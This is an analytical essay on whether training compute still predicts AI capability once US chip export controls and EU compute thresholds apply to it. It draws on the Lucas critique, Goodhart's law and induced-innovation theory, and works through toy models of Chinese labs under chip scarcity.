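# Does Compute Still Predict AI Capability Once It Is Regulated?

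## What is regulated and what compute is taken to predict

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. The most compute-intensive models have lately used about five times more each year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and models trained with more compute have generally performed better. Forecasters therefore use training compute to estimate how capable future systems will be. Governments also use it in regulation. The United States restricts sales of AI chips to China, and the European Union places extra duties on developers whose models exceed a set amount of training compute. Both policies draw on a relationship between compute and capability that researchers first measured when developers could buy as many chips as they could afford and had no legal reason to limit training compute. It is an open question whether the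 relationship holds once the policies are in force.

A hypothetical forecaster in the autumn of 2022 has to predict, after new US chip controls, what Chinese labs will achieve by the end of 2024. She knows from *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) that the training compute of milestone systems had doubled about every six months since 2010, and she knows roughly how performance had risen with it. On 7 October, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced limits on China's ability to buy or make certain high-end chips, in a press release titled *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, explained that the restrictions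 stopped Nvidia and AMD from selling their high-end AI chips in China.

Suppose the controls hold a Chinese lab at its 2022 level of compute for two years. If its rivals keep doubling their compute every six months, the lab ends up with a sixteenth of what they have. For the very largest models, Sevilla and colleagues found a slower doubling time of about ten months, though from only 16 systems. At that pace the lab would have about a fifth of its rivals' compute, so even the compute forecast is uncertain. Capability is harder to forecast, because the labs in the records chose their methods when chips were for sale, and a lab that cannot get chips may choose other methods.

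### Counting the operations

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one addition or multiplication. FLOP measures the total number of operations, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of one Nvidia A100 chip, which performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its rated speed.

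Most estimates start from the model itself. The usual approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model) and D is the number of tokens (the word fragments of the training text). The six is a count of work per parameter per token: about two operations to process the token and about four more to calculate how the parameter should change. Many recent models route each token through only part of the network, a design known as a mixture of experts, and for these N has to be the number of *active* parameters.

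A hypothetical model has 200 billion parameters, of which 20 billion are active for any one token, and is trained on 10 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 6 × (20 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12), or 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 200 billion parameters would give 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is ten times too high and would wrongly place the model above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) use total parameters in the formula, but only for dense models, in which every parameter is active for every token.

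The formula also shows that a model's size is a poor proxy for its training compute. In the annex to its guidelines, the European Commission calculates that a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens takes 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. A model with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens takes 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly twice as much, with less than a sixth of the parameters.

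The other method estimates compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that peak they achieved (the utilisation). A thousand Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second, would train the imaginary model in about five weeks at 40% utilisation. Outsiders rarely know the utilisation. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) took 15% to 35% as the likely range for the main training phase at two Chinese companies. That range alone can change an estimate by more than a factor of two. The European Commission expects developers, who can read their own logs, to estimate their compute to within 30%.

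Definitions also differ on where training starts and stops. The term usually covers only the final run, which produces the released model. For the largest models, the European Commission also counts the compute spent on generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer threw away. It excludes failed experiments and, when a model is distilled (trained on the outputs of a stronger "parent" model), the compute that trained the parent. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long first phase on general text, because the fine-tuning that follows usually added about 1% to the total. (That figure dates from 2024, before developers put large amounts of compute into reinforcement learning after pre-training.) But Heim and Koessler also report that improvements made after pre-training can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A distilled model's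 total may also omit the compute that trained its parent. For this reason, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates how fast models have become more efficient, drops distilled models from its data.

### From one training run to the frontier

A lab uses far more compute than its final training runs require. *R&D compute* is all the compute it uses to develop models, including small-scale experiments, failed runs, synthetic data generation and models it never releases. Denain and Wu, writing for the research group Epoch AI, put final training runs at 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, the last two both Chinese companies. The shares of FLOP probably differ from these shares of spending, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than a long final run does. At $2 per chip-hour, the imaginary model's final run would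 cost about $1.7 million. If its developer divided its budget as Z.ai did, its total R&D compute would cost about $14 million.

A chip shortage reduces the compute a lab has for all of its R&D. The lab can respond by cutting experiments and keeping its final training run at full size. Its training compute would then look normal in a table, even though the lab had lost much of its ability to find out what works.

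*Compute efficiency* is the capability a developer gets per unit of training compute, usually given as a multiple of some reference model or date. If one lab needs 4 × 10^24 FLOP to reach a certain test score and another needs 10^24, the second lab is four times as efficient at that score. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) uses the same term for performance per dollar, which also improves when chips get cheaper, and calls the quantity defined here *algorithmic efficiency*. It gives the example of image recognition, where better algorithms halved the compute needed for a fixed accuracy every nine months between 2012 and 2022. For AI models more broadly, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a gain of roughly two to six times a year.

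*Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by compute efficiency. If the imaginary model's developer is five times as efficient as the reference, its 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP count as 6 × 10^24 effective FLOP, the amount the reference methods would have needed to do as well. The result depends on the test, because a lab that is five times as efficient at mathematics may be only twice as efficient at writing. Nobody can calculate effective compute until the model has been tested. For these reasons, Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using it, although they think it would track risk at least as well as raw compute does.

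The *frontier* is the highest capability that any model has reached at a given date. One of the broadest scales for measuring it is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily, fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If GPT-5 is the best model available on a given date, the frontier is 150, and a lab whose best model scores 130 is 20 points behind. Epoch AI warns that developers can tune models to benchmarks, and that makers of open-weight models (those anyone can download) seem to do so more aggressively, so the index may overstate the capability of those models.

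### Why compute became the indicator

AI developers need data, algorithms, skilled people and compute. Forecasters and officials settled on compute largely because it is the one they can measure. They can total the compute used in a training run in FLOP, but there is no comparable unit for the quality of a dataset or an algorithm. Sevilla and colleagues called compute the "most readily quantified factor" in progress and treated it as a proxy for the rest.

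Training compute is also known before the model exists, because a developer planning a large run has to book thousands of chips for weeks or months and works out the number of operations beforehand. A regulator can therefore ask for the figure in advance, while test scores are available only after training. Heim and Koessler point out that companies that rent out computing can also check how much a customer used without seeing its code or data.

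A government can also withhold compute. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, and giving them to one user takes nothing from another. But chips are physical objects, and a handful of firms control key steps in designing and making them. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) base the case for governing compute on four properties: it is detectable, excludable, quantifiable, and produced by a very concentrated supply chain.

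These properties make compute convenient to govern, but they don't make it a good predictor of capability. Its predictive value rests on scaling laws, the measured regularities by which a model's errors fall as its training compute grows. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that compute is only indirectly related to risk: compute correlates with a model's error on its training task, that error correlates with what the model can do, and what it can do correlates with risk, each imperfectly. They still argue that developers will find a compute threshold hard to evade, because cutting compute also cuts capability. That holds "for a given model architecture and training algorithm", but a developer under pressure can change both. Heim and Koessler regard efficiency gains as the field's natural progress rather than as evasion, and they expect any weakening of the link between compute and capability to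 be gradual. These views are reasonable when access to compute is unrestricted, but less reliable for a lab that has lost access to chips, because it has an especially strong reason to find ways to use less compute.

The rules come in two kinds. Export controls limit who can get advanced chips, to change how much compute a lab has. Thresholds attach duties, such as notifying a regulator or testing for dangerous abilities, to any model trained with more than a stated amount of compute.

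### Three claims about compute

The claim that compute predicts capability may mean any of three things, and people often present evidence against one as evidence against all three.

One claim is that compute predicts the frontier, meaning that the best model in the world at a given time will be one trained with a great deal of compute, and that the frontier will advance about as fast as the largest training runs grow. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) supports this with data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It attributes 80–90% of the performance of frontier models on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to the amount of compute. The compute of the top-scoring model grew by a factor of nearly 5,000 over the period, far more than the paper's estimates of the efficiency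 gain from progress shared across the field (7.5-fold) or the most efficient developer's advantage over small ones (roughly 60-fold). One exception is GPT-5, which Epoch AI notes broke OpenAI's pattern of raising training compute about a hundredfold with each generation of GPT.

The same data give much weaker support to a different claim, that compute predicts what any one lab can do. Across all 809 models, compute accounts for 32% of the variation in scores. Mertens and colleagues estimate that some developers get many times more out of their compute than others, and even within a single company, after allowing for release date, a model near the top of the efficiency range makes 41 times better use of its compute than one near the bottom. Compute can still explain most of the movement of the frontier, because frontier models differ from earlier ones in compute by factors of thousands, and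 a factor of 41 is modest by comparison. But two rival labs in the same year may differ in compute by only a factor of five or ten, which a difference in skill can easily outweigh.

As techniques improve, a given amount of compute produces a more capable model, so a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2027 should be more capable than one trained with the same amount in 2023. Hardly anyone who studies the subject disputes this. If efficiency triples every year, a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today will take 1.1 × 10^24 in two years. Mertens and colleagues found that the compute major developers needed for a modest score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold in about two years.

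Pilz and colleagues explain why that decline does not undermine the claim about the frontier. Rising efficiency has an *access effect*, which lets more developers afford a given level of performance, and a *performance effect*, which lets every developer get more from its budget. The largest spenders benefit too, so they stay ahead unless performance reaches a ceiling. If compute still predicts the frontier, we should therefore expect cheap models to match last year's best. It would be more surprising if a lab with far less compute matched the best current models and kept doing so without borrowing from them.

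The forecaster of 2022 needs the claim about individual labs, which is the weaker of the two that might survive. Suppose a Chinese lab starts level with the leaders, its compute then stays flat while theirs quadruples every year, and efficiency triples every year for everyone. After two years, the lab has nine times the effective compute it began with. The leaders passed that point in their eleventh month, so she predicts a gap of about 13 months. If the shortage instead pushes the lab to improve its efficiency sixfold a year, the upper end of the range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and the leaders carry on as before, the predicted gap falls to about seven months under the same controls and with the same chips. She cannot tell which rate to use from the records of labs that could buy as many chips as they wanted.

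## The Lucas critique applied to compute and capability

Economists faced the 2022 forecaster's problem half a century earlier. By the early 1970s they had built large statistical models of national economies, fitted them to post-war data, and used them to compare policies that governments had not yet tried. The models forecast the next few quarters well, but Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that this was no reason to trust the policy comparisons. People take the policies they expect into account when they make decisions, so a new policy changes their decisions and therefore the relationships that economists have estimated. Economists call this argument the Lucas critique.

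### Lucas's argument

Lucas began with the framework his colleagues used. Let y stand for the state of the economy, x for the outside forces acting on it (including taxes and other policies), and ε for random shocks. The state in the next period is then

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t))

where θ is a list of numbers estimated from past data, such as the share of extra income that households spend. To judge a new tax, an economist would put the new x into the formula, keep the old θ, and calculate the result. Lucas objected that θ is a summary of people's decisions, which depend on what they expect the government to do. If λ is the rule by which the government sets its policy, the formula should read

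y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ(λ), ε(t))

Changing the rule now changes both x and θ, but a calculation with the old θ includes only the change in x.

One of Lucas's examples is the Phillips curve, the observation that unemployment tends to be low, and output high, when inflation is high. When the price of a firm's product goes up, the firm should produce more if customers want more of that product, but it has no reason to if all prices are rising together. The firm cannot tell which is happening, so it hedges and produces a little more. Output therefore rises above its trend whenever inflation is higher than firms expected.

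Suppose firms expect 2% inflation, and each point of unexpected inflation raises output by half a percent. An economist who plots output against inflation finds a reliable relationship, with output 1% above trend in years with 4% inflation. The government decides to run 4% inflation permanently and expects to keep the extra output. But firms come to expect 4%, so it no longer surprises them and output returns to trend. The economist could not have seen this coming from the old data, because the relationship held for as long as the old policy lasted.

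The line in this example is a *reduced-form relationship*, an observed correlation that mixes technology with the choices people made under the old rules. A *structural relationship* is one that stays the same under a given policy change, so a relationship can be structural for one change and not for another. The firms' response to a surprise, half a percent per point, stays the same when average inflation changes, but it shrinks when a policy makes inflation more erratic. In Lucas's model the response is proportional to τ²/(σ² + τ²), where τ² is the variance of individual prices around the general level and σ² is the variance of the general level around what firms expected. If the two variances start out equal, the fraction is a half. If σ² then triples, the fraction drops to a quarter, because firms attribute more of any price rise to general inflation.

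The idea predates Lucas. Ragnar Frisch had discussed the "autonomy" of economic relations in 1938, meaning how well a relation holds when other parts of the system change. In 1944 Trygve Haavelmo illustrated autonomy with a driver who records precisely how a car's speed depends on the throttle on a flat, dry road. The record is of little use on a hill, though the laws governing the engine still apply there. Lucas said that little in his paper was original, and he named Frank Knight, Jacob Marschak and Jan Tinbergen among his predecessors.

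Lucas also calculated how large the errors could be. In one example, the government gives a tax credit to firms that buy equipment. If it offers the credit often but always withdraws it soon, firms rush to buy while it lasts, and the credit's effect on investment is about seven times as large as when they believe it is permanent. If the credit is absent for five years on average and then in force for one, the ratio is about 4.5. Expectations could matter just as much for chips. A lab that expects export controls to tighten has a reason to buy early, while one that expects them to loosen can wait, so the same rule may lead to different stocks of chips. Lucas thought economists could hope to forecast people's responses when the government follows a known rule, but not when it makes a series of decisions with no announced pattern.

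Lucas also explained how a model could forecast well and still be wrong about the effects of a policy change. Forecasters kept correcting their equations, for example by lowering an estimate when recent predictions had been too high. This works while the model's parameters, θ, drift slowly. Similarly, someone who re-estimates the relationship between compute and capability every year may track the frontier quite accurately but still be unable to predict how a chip ban would affect a particular lab.

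### From inflation to chips

No author appears to have applied the Lucas critique to AI compute by name, so this section has to reconstruct the argument. Tom Hwang, an economist in the Canadian government, comes close in *The economics of compute export controls* (2026). He complains that the policy debate relies on "static capacity estimates" that leave out how restrictions change investment and substitution. He cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that without chip exports the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China, and that unrestricted sales of Nvidia's H200 chip could reduce the advantage to 1.2 times. Converting these compute ratios into capability ratios requires knowing how labs on each side would respond. A commenter on Hwang's post doubted that anyone has the data to model this, since outsiders know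 little about which Chinese companies rent which chips or how easily they can substitute other inputs.

In Lucas's terms, compute is part of x, the export rules are λ, and θ describes how much capability a lab gets from its compute. For a fixed training method, θ is largely an engineering fact that doesn't depend on anyone's expectations. But labs choose their training methods, how many experiments to run, and whom to hire, and the critique applies to those choices.

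A toy model makes the difference visible. Let capability K be the base-10 logarithm of effective compute, so that

K = log10(compute) + log10(efficiency)

and one unit of K is a tenfold increase in effective compute. Before the control, labs with more compute also tend to be more efficient. Say that a lab with ten times as much compute as another is typically twice as efficient. Its K is then higher by 1 because of the compute and by 0.3 because of the efficiency. A forecaster who plots K against the logarithm of compute for all the labs finds a slope of 1.3.

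The control now cuts one lab's compute tenfold. The forecaster uses the old slope to predict that the lab's K will fall by 1.3. The actual fall depends on how the lab's efficiency changes.

| Efficiency after the control | Actual fall in K | The forecast of 1.30 was |
|---|---|---|
| Three times as high | 0.52 | too pessimistic by 0.78 |
| Unchanged | 1.00 | too pessimistic by 0.30 |
| Half as high | 1.30 | right |
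| A quarter as high | 1.60 | too optimistic by 0.30 |

In every row, the tenfold loss of compute by itself lowers capability by exactly 1. That coefficient is the structural part of the model. It is constant here by definition, and only experiments can show whether real scaling laws are as stable. The slope of 1.3 was a reduced-form relationship, which also included the old pattern of who was efficient.

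Each row has a plausible explanation. Efficiency might triple because scarcity gives the lab's engineers a reason to find ways to use less compute, a response that economists call induced innovation. It might stay the same if big labs were more efficient only because they hired better researchers, who keep their skills when the supply of chips is cut off. In that case nobody has responded to the policy, and the forecaster has mistaken a correlation for a cause. Efficiency might halve because the lab no longer has enough compute to run the experiments it needs, and it might fall to a quarter if its best people also leave for places with more chips.

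We can't tell from the Lucas critique alone whether controls will do more or less than expected. The same is true of the direction of the error in Lucas's own example of household spending. If a government gives a household a supplement that grows steadily over time, a forecast based on past spending will be permanently wrong, but it can be too high or too low depending on the numbers. In debates about AI, people usually raise the possibility of adaptation to argue that controls do less than expected, but the critique alone equally supports the worry that they do more.

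The difference is large in practice. Suppose the lab was level with the leaders before the cut and the leaders' effective compute grows twelvefold a year, as in the earlier example of the 2022 forecaster (four times the compute and three times the efficiency). A deficit of 1.30 then puts the lab about 14 months behind, and a deficit of 0.52 about six months.

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), a commentary on the Chinese lab's success, suggested that the controls may be accelerating China's AI progress because engineers there are finding ways to use limited computing more efficiently. The claim about efficiency is much easier to believe than the claim about faster progress. In the toy model, a lab that loses nine-tenths of its compute comes out ahead only if the cut raises its efficiency more than tenfold beyond the gains it would have made anyway.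 Lucas made a similar distinction in a footnote, where he set aside shifts that come from technological change rather than policy. If efficiency triples at every lab over the same period, a tripling at the Chinese lab is no evidence of a response to scarcity.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) gives three reasons for thinking that chips are no longer a secure chokepoint: algorithmic adaptation, gaps in enforcement and a growing grey market. Only the first is a change in efficiency. The other two mean that the lab lost less compute than the rules intended, which can look the same in the data. K would fall by 0.52 if compute dropped tenfold and efficiency tripled, but the old slope of 1.3 predicts the same fall if compute dropped only 2.5-fold. An observer who does not know how many chips the lab has cannot tell whether the old relationship or the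 control failed.

The forecaster can also miss a real loss if the lab cuts only its experiments. Training compute doesn't change, so she predicts no fall in K, but K falls by 0.3 if efficiency halves.

### Why economists often failed to find the effect

Few economists dispute Lucas's logic, but many have questioned how much it matters. Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, examined the evidence in every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's paper. They found virtually no empirical support for the critique and reported numerous studies that refuted it for particular economic relationships.

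Studies of the US central bank had found that it changed how it set interest rates around 1980, yet simple models based only on past data seemed to remain stable. To explain this, Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, simulated economies in which the critique was true by construction. People looked ahead and knew the central bank's rule, which changed halfway through 240 quarters of data. He then fitted a simple backward-looking model to each half and applied a standard test for a break between them, using 5,000 simulated histories for each combination of economy and rule change. The test should flag a break about 5% of the time even when there is none. With forward-looking people and a real change of rule, the median rate was only 6%, and the highest was 15.8%.

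The break was small. Rudebusch points out that a reduced-form relationship can look stable either because the policy changed only slightly or because behaviour depends only weakly on policy. His results were especially sensitive to his assumption about how strongly the economy reacts to interest rates. Jesper Lindé did find significant shifts in simulated data, but Rudebusch considers Lindé's model a poor description of the economy.

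Other economists were less willing to abandon the critique. In a 2006 working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, Lubik and Surico wrote that it comes about as close to a natural law as macroeconomics can get. They were surprised that it lacked empirical support and set out to explain why.

*Modest policy interventions* (Leeper and Zha, 2003) is probably the more useful reply for compute. Leeper and Zha wanted to know when a central bank can safely use a model that assumes people's behaviour will not change. In their theoretical economy, money grows either slowly or fast, and the public has to infer the current policy from past growth. An unexpected change in the money supply has a direct effect on prices and output. If it makes people think the policy itself has changed, it also has what Leeper and Zha call an expectations-formation effect, which is the one Lucas worried about.

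Leeper and Zha divide the direct effect of a proposed action by the standard deviation of such effects in the past. If the result is well below two, they call the action *modest*, because people have seen similar actions before and have no reason to revise their beliefs. Many of the options that US central bankers routinely discuss are modest by this test. Leeper and Zha also found that a small, persistent change is more likely to make a model unreliable than a large, brief one.

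Export controls look far from modest by this standard. If late deliveries and budget changes normally leave a lab's supply of compute a factor of 1.5 above or below its plans, and we treat that factor as one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale, then a tenfold cut is nearly six standard deviations. The controls also last for years, and everyone affected knows about them. A lab probably won't rethink its research programme because a shipment arrives three months late, but it may well do so because of a ban that its managers expect to last. The reassuring findings from monetary policy therefore don't easily apply to export controls, because they come from changes that were small compared with the loss of most of an essential input.

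Leeper and Zha also borrow a point from the economist Leonid Hurwicz, that the fewer assumptions a model makes about how its parts work, the smaller the range of changes under which it remains reliable. A curve fitted to compute and test scores rests on very few such assumptions, so it may predict well for a lab whose budget grows a little faster than planned but badly for one that has lost its supplier.

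### How to test for invariance

Rudebusch quotes Lucas and Thomas Sargent as saying that whether a model is structural is an empirical question. Robert Engle and David Hendry published a test for this in 1993. The economist first studies the input's history to identify when policy changed it. She then checks whether those policy changes help to explain the outcome once she has allowed for the input. If they do, the relationship between input and outcome has shifted with the policy. If the input changed sharply and the relationship held steady, the relationship is invariant to that policy, a property that econometricians call super exogeneity. Ericsson and Irons used tests of this kind on the demand for money in the United Kingdom and concluded that the Lucas critique did not apply to it.

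To run such a test on the chip controls, a researcher would need to know how much compute Chinese labs had before and after October 2022, including chips they smuggled in or rented abroad. Without a demonstrable drop in compute, there is no policy shock to test. The researcher would also need to know when the drop occurred, because a lab that stockpiled chips would not be constrained until long after the rules took effect. The compute figures would have to cover R&D as well as training. Benchmark scores would have to be comparable across countries and hard to tune for, and the researcher would have to treat distilled models separately.

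Because efficiency has risen everywhere, she would also need to compare the labs under controls with similar labs elsewhere to see whether their efficiency rose faster or more slowly. In the toy model, a threefold gain at the Chinese lab and no gain at the others would count as a response to scarcity. If the Chinese lab were instead half as efficient as the others, that would suggest damage from lost experiments. The comparison would still be imperfect, because a US lab may copy efficient methods that a Chinese lab has published, which would make the response look smaller than it was.

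A few years of data may not be enough to show whether the relationship between compute and capability has changed. Rudebusch had 240 quarters of data and specified exactly when the policy had changed, yet his test still missed the break most of the time. A researcher with a short list of Chinese models and uncertain figures for their compute could easily find no change when there had been a substantial one. However, the chip controls were probably a much larger shock than the change in interest rate policy, and larger shocks are easier to detect.

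### When the forecast itself changes the outcome

So far, policy has been taken as given, with labs responding to it. But forecasts of AI capability are public, and their readers include officials who write export rules and investors who pay for data centres, so a forecast may change the capability it predicts.

In 1928, Oskar Morgenstern argued that any authoritative economic forecast would change people's behaviour and so invalidate itself (recounted in *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023). In 1954, however, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that at least one forecast will still come true after it is published if the outcome depends continuously on the forecast, with no sudden jumps, and both lie within the same fixed range.

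Suppose a research institute publishes a forecast of the gap between Chinese and US models, and US officials tighten the controls more when the predicted gap is short. Suppose also that the actual gap in months is 18 minus half the forecast. A forecast of six months then leads to a gap of 15, because officials respond by tightening the controls. A forecast of 12 months leads to a gap of 12, so that forecast is accurate even after officials respond to it.

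Governments often change policy in steps, however. Suppose officials tighten the rules only if the institute forecasts a gap below 12 months, and the gap then becomes 18 months. If the forecast is 12 months or more, they leave the rules alone and the gap is eight months. Any forecast the institute publishes will then be wrong, even if it knows exactly how the officials and the labs will behave.

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) brought the problem into machine learning. They call a prediction *performative* if it influences its own target. For example, a bank that judges a borrower risky may charge a high interest rate, which makes a default more likely. The usual remedy is to re-estimate the model whenever new data come in. Perdomo and colleagues proved that under certain conditions, above all that the world does not react too strongly to the model, this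 process converges to a *performatively stable* model, one that best fits the data that its own use helps produce.

A stable model need not be the best one available. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate this with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose the coin has a 70% chance of heads if the forecaster says 50%, and each five points she adds to her forecast raise that chance by one point. If she says 70%, the true chance becomes 74%. If she corrects her forecast to 74%, the chance rises to 74.8%, and the two soon meet at 75%, the stable forecast. But if she is scored on squared error, she would do better to say 83%. The true chance would then be about 77%, so her forecast would be less accurate, but the coin would be more biased and therefore easier to predict. They call this *steering*, as opposed to learning.

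These papers concern companies that make predictions about millions of individuals. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this with the older economic case, in which a single public forecast affects everyone. Forecasts about compute are closer to the economic case, but the idea of a stable point still fits the recent history of AI fairly well. If investors believe that compute produces capability, they give the most money to the labs with the largest training plans. Those labs can then hire the best researchers and run the most experiments, and their models perform best. The data confirm the belief, and investors act on it again the next year.

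More compute does improve a model when the method stays the same, so the belief may still be true. But the data contain few well-funded, talented labs that tried to advance with little compute, so nobody can see how such labs would have done. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because the data that a model helps to produce can't be used to tell whether another model might do better. Export controls have interrupted the pattern by pushing some capable labs to work with little compute, which investors would not have chosen for them.

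## Goodhart's law and induced innovation as rival explanations

If a lab with few chips releases a model more capable than its recorded compute would predict, the lab may have used unrecorded compute, or the shortage of chips may have led it to find better methods. Goodhart's law, a maxim from monetary policy, gives a reason to doubt the records, while the economic theory of induced innovation gives a reason to expect better methods. Writers often conflate both ideas with the Lucas critique, but the three lead to different forecasts, and testing each one requires different evidence.

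### Goodhart's law

In 1971 the British monetary authorities changed how they managed money and credit. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, called the experience "troublesome and at times unhappy" in *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984), a reprint of a 1975 paper. Central banks were then choosing monetary targets based on past statistical relationships, which broke down. In a later account, reposted on a blog as *goodharts law* (2018), Goodhart wrote that the oil shock, high inflation and property crash of 1973–74 might have weakened these relationships anyway, but he was struck that the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures central banks had chosen as targets. He told a conference in Sydney in 1975, as a throwaway joke, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

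Goodhart's comparison between targeted and untargeted measures could also work for compute. AI developers have changed their methods a lot since 2022, so the link between compute and capability could have weakened even without regulation. But if that link weakened more than the link between capability and a measure that no rule targets, such as the number of researchers at a lab, the rules would be the more likely cause.

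Goodhart's law began as a joke that didn't include a mechanism, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) later described four. In the paper's setup, a regulator has a goal but can act only on a proxy for it. For a compute threshold, the goal is to find the models most likely to be dangerous, and the proxy is training compute. For export controls, the goal is to hold back China's AI capability, and the proxy is its supply of chips.

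*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. If the proxy equals the goal plus a random error, and the goal and the error have equal variance, a model two points above average on the proxy will typically be only one point above average on the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. A compute threshold has this flaw from the start, because some models exceed it only through wasteful training. But the noise predates the rule, so it can't explain a relationship that breaks down afterwards.

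*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when the proxy moves into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant mention instruments that read too low when the wind is faster than they were designed for. Records from before 2022 contain few rich, talented labs with little compute, so a forecast for such a lab is an extrapolation and may fail for that reason alone.

In *causal* Goodhart, the regulator's action changes the relationship. Someone who uses past wind speeds to plan a wind farm may find that the windmills slow the wind. Similarly, export controls take away a lab's chips but not its good researchers, so chips and good researchers no longer go together. The toy model's case of unchanged efficiency is an example of causal Goodhart.

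*Adversarial* Goodhart involves people whose goals differ from the regulator's. Manheim and Garrabrant include the "cobra effect" in this category, named after a supposed episode in colonial India in which people bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. A developer facing a compute threshold might leave part of a training run out of the total it reports, or move work into a phase that the rule doesn't count. Chip designers can respond too. Nvidia developed the H800 for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. In *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025), the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, describes it as roughly an H100 with lower bandwidth, so data moves between chips more slowly. Chinese companies could import it until the United States tightened the rules in October 2023.

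The causal and adversarial variants of Goodhart's law fit export controls best, and the regressional and adversarial variants fit thresholds. Causal Goodhart is so close to the Lucas critique that the two would be hard to distinguish with data. The adversarial variant leads to a distinct prediction that compute records become misleading once people have a reason to hide compute.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) suggests that export controls may have made Chinese owners more secretive about their machines, especially if they used smuggled chips. Its database gained fewer Chinese systems in 2021 and 2022, but the number added rose again in 2024. The database consistently covered between 10% and 20% of China's total computing performance, as estimated by the research firm IDC. This steady share suggests that secrecy did not make the records much worse, unless IDC missed the same hidden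 machines. However, the database omits at least 80% of the total, so it was never a good guide to how much computing power any one lab had.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law *weak* when pushing the proxy further is useless for the goal, and *strong* when it is harmful. They prove that the law is more likely to hold when the proxy and the goal often differ by extreme amounts. For export controls, a weak effect would mean that tightening the rules further no longer slows Chinese AI, and a strong effect would mean that it speeds Chinese AI up. Evidence that controls have become less effective is therefore not evidence that they have backfired.

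### What scarcity does to invention

In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), the British economist John Hicks argued that a change in the relative prices of inputs "is itself a spur to invention", aimed at using less of whatever has become expensive. The idea is plausible but incomplete, because inventors also have reasons to improve inputs that are cheap and plentiful.

*Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) distinguishes two forces. The *price effect* encourages inventors to economise on scarce inputs, because each unit saved is worth more. The *market size effect* encourages them to improve abundant inputs, because an improvement then applies to more units. Which force is stronger depends on the *elasticity of substitution* (σ), which measures how easily one input can replace another. If chips become 1% more expensive relative to researchers' time, a lab with a σ of 0.5 reduces its ratio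 of chips to researchers by 0.5%, and a lab with a σ of 2 reduces it by 2%.

In *Localized and Biased Technologies*, Acemoglu (2014) considers two inputs and inventions that can each make only one of them more productive. When one input is scarce, inventors raise its productivity if the elasticity of substitution between the inputs (σ) is below 1, and raise the productivity of the abundant input if σ is above 1.

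Let C be a lab's compute and R its research staff, and let A(C) and A(R) stand for how productive its technology makes each of them. In the simplest version of the model, once invention has fully adjusted,

A(C) / A(R) is proportional to (C / R)^(σ − 1)

The table shows what happens when compute falls tenfold and the number of researchers stays the same.

| σ | Productivity of compute relative to researchers | Effective compute relative to effective research staff |
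|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times higher | 3.2 times lower |
| 1 | unchanged | 10 times lower |
| 1.5 | 3.2 times lower | 32 times lower |

Even when σ is 0.5, invention makes up only part of the loss. It would make up all of it only if σ were zero, meaning researchers couldn't replace any compute. This kind of induced innovation can therefore reduce the effect of export controls, but it can't leave a lab with more effective compute than it would have had without them. That could happen only if scarcity also increased the total amount of research, perhaps by prompting the government to pay for more.

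The model describes whole economies in which inventors sell to many customers, so it is only a rough guide to a single lab. It also leaves out learning by doing. In 1969 Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz suggested that firms mostly improve the techniques they already use. Acemoglu points out that, if so, scarcity *slows* progress with the scarce input, whatever the value of σ. For example, a lab with too few chips to run a very large cluster gets no practice in running one.

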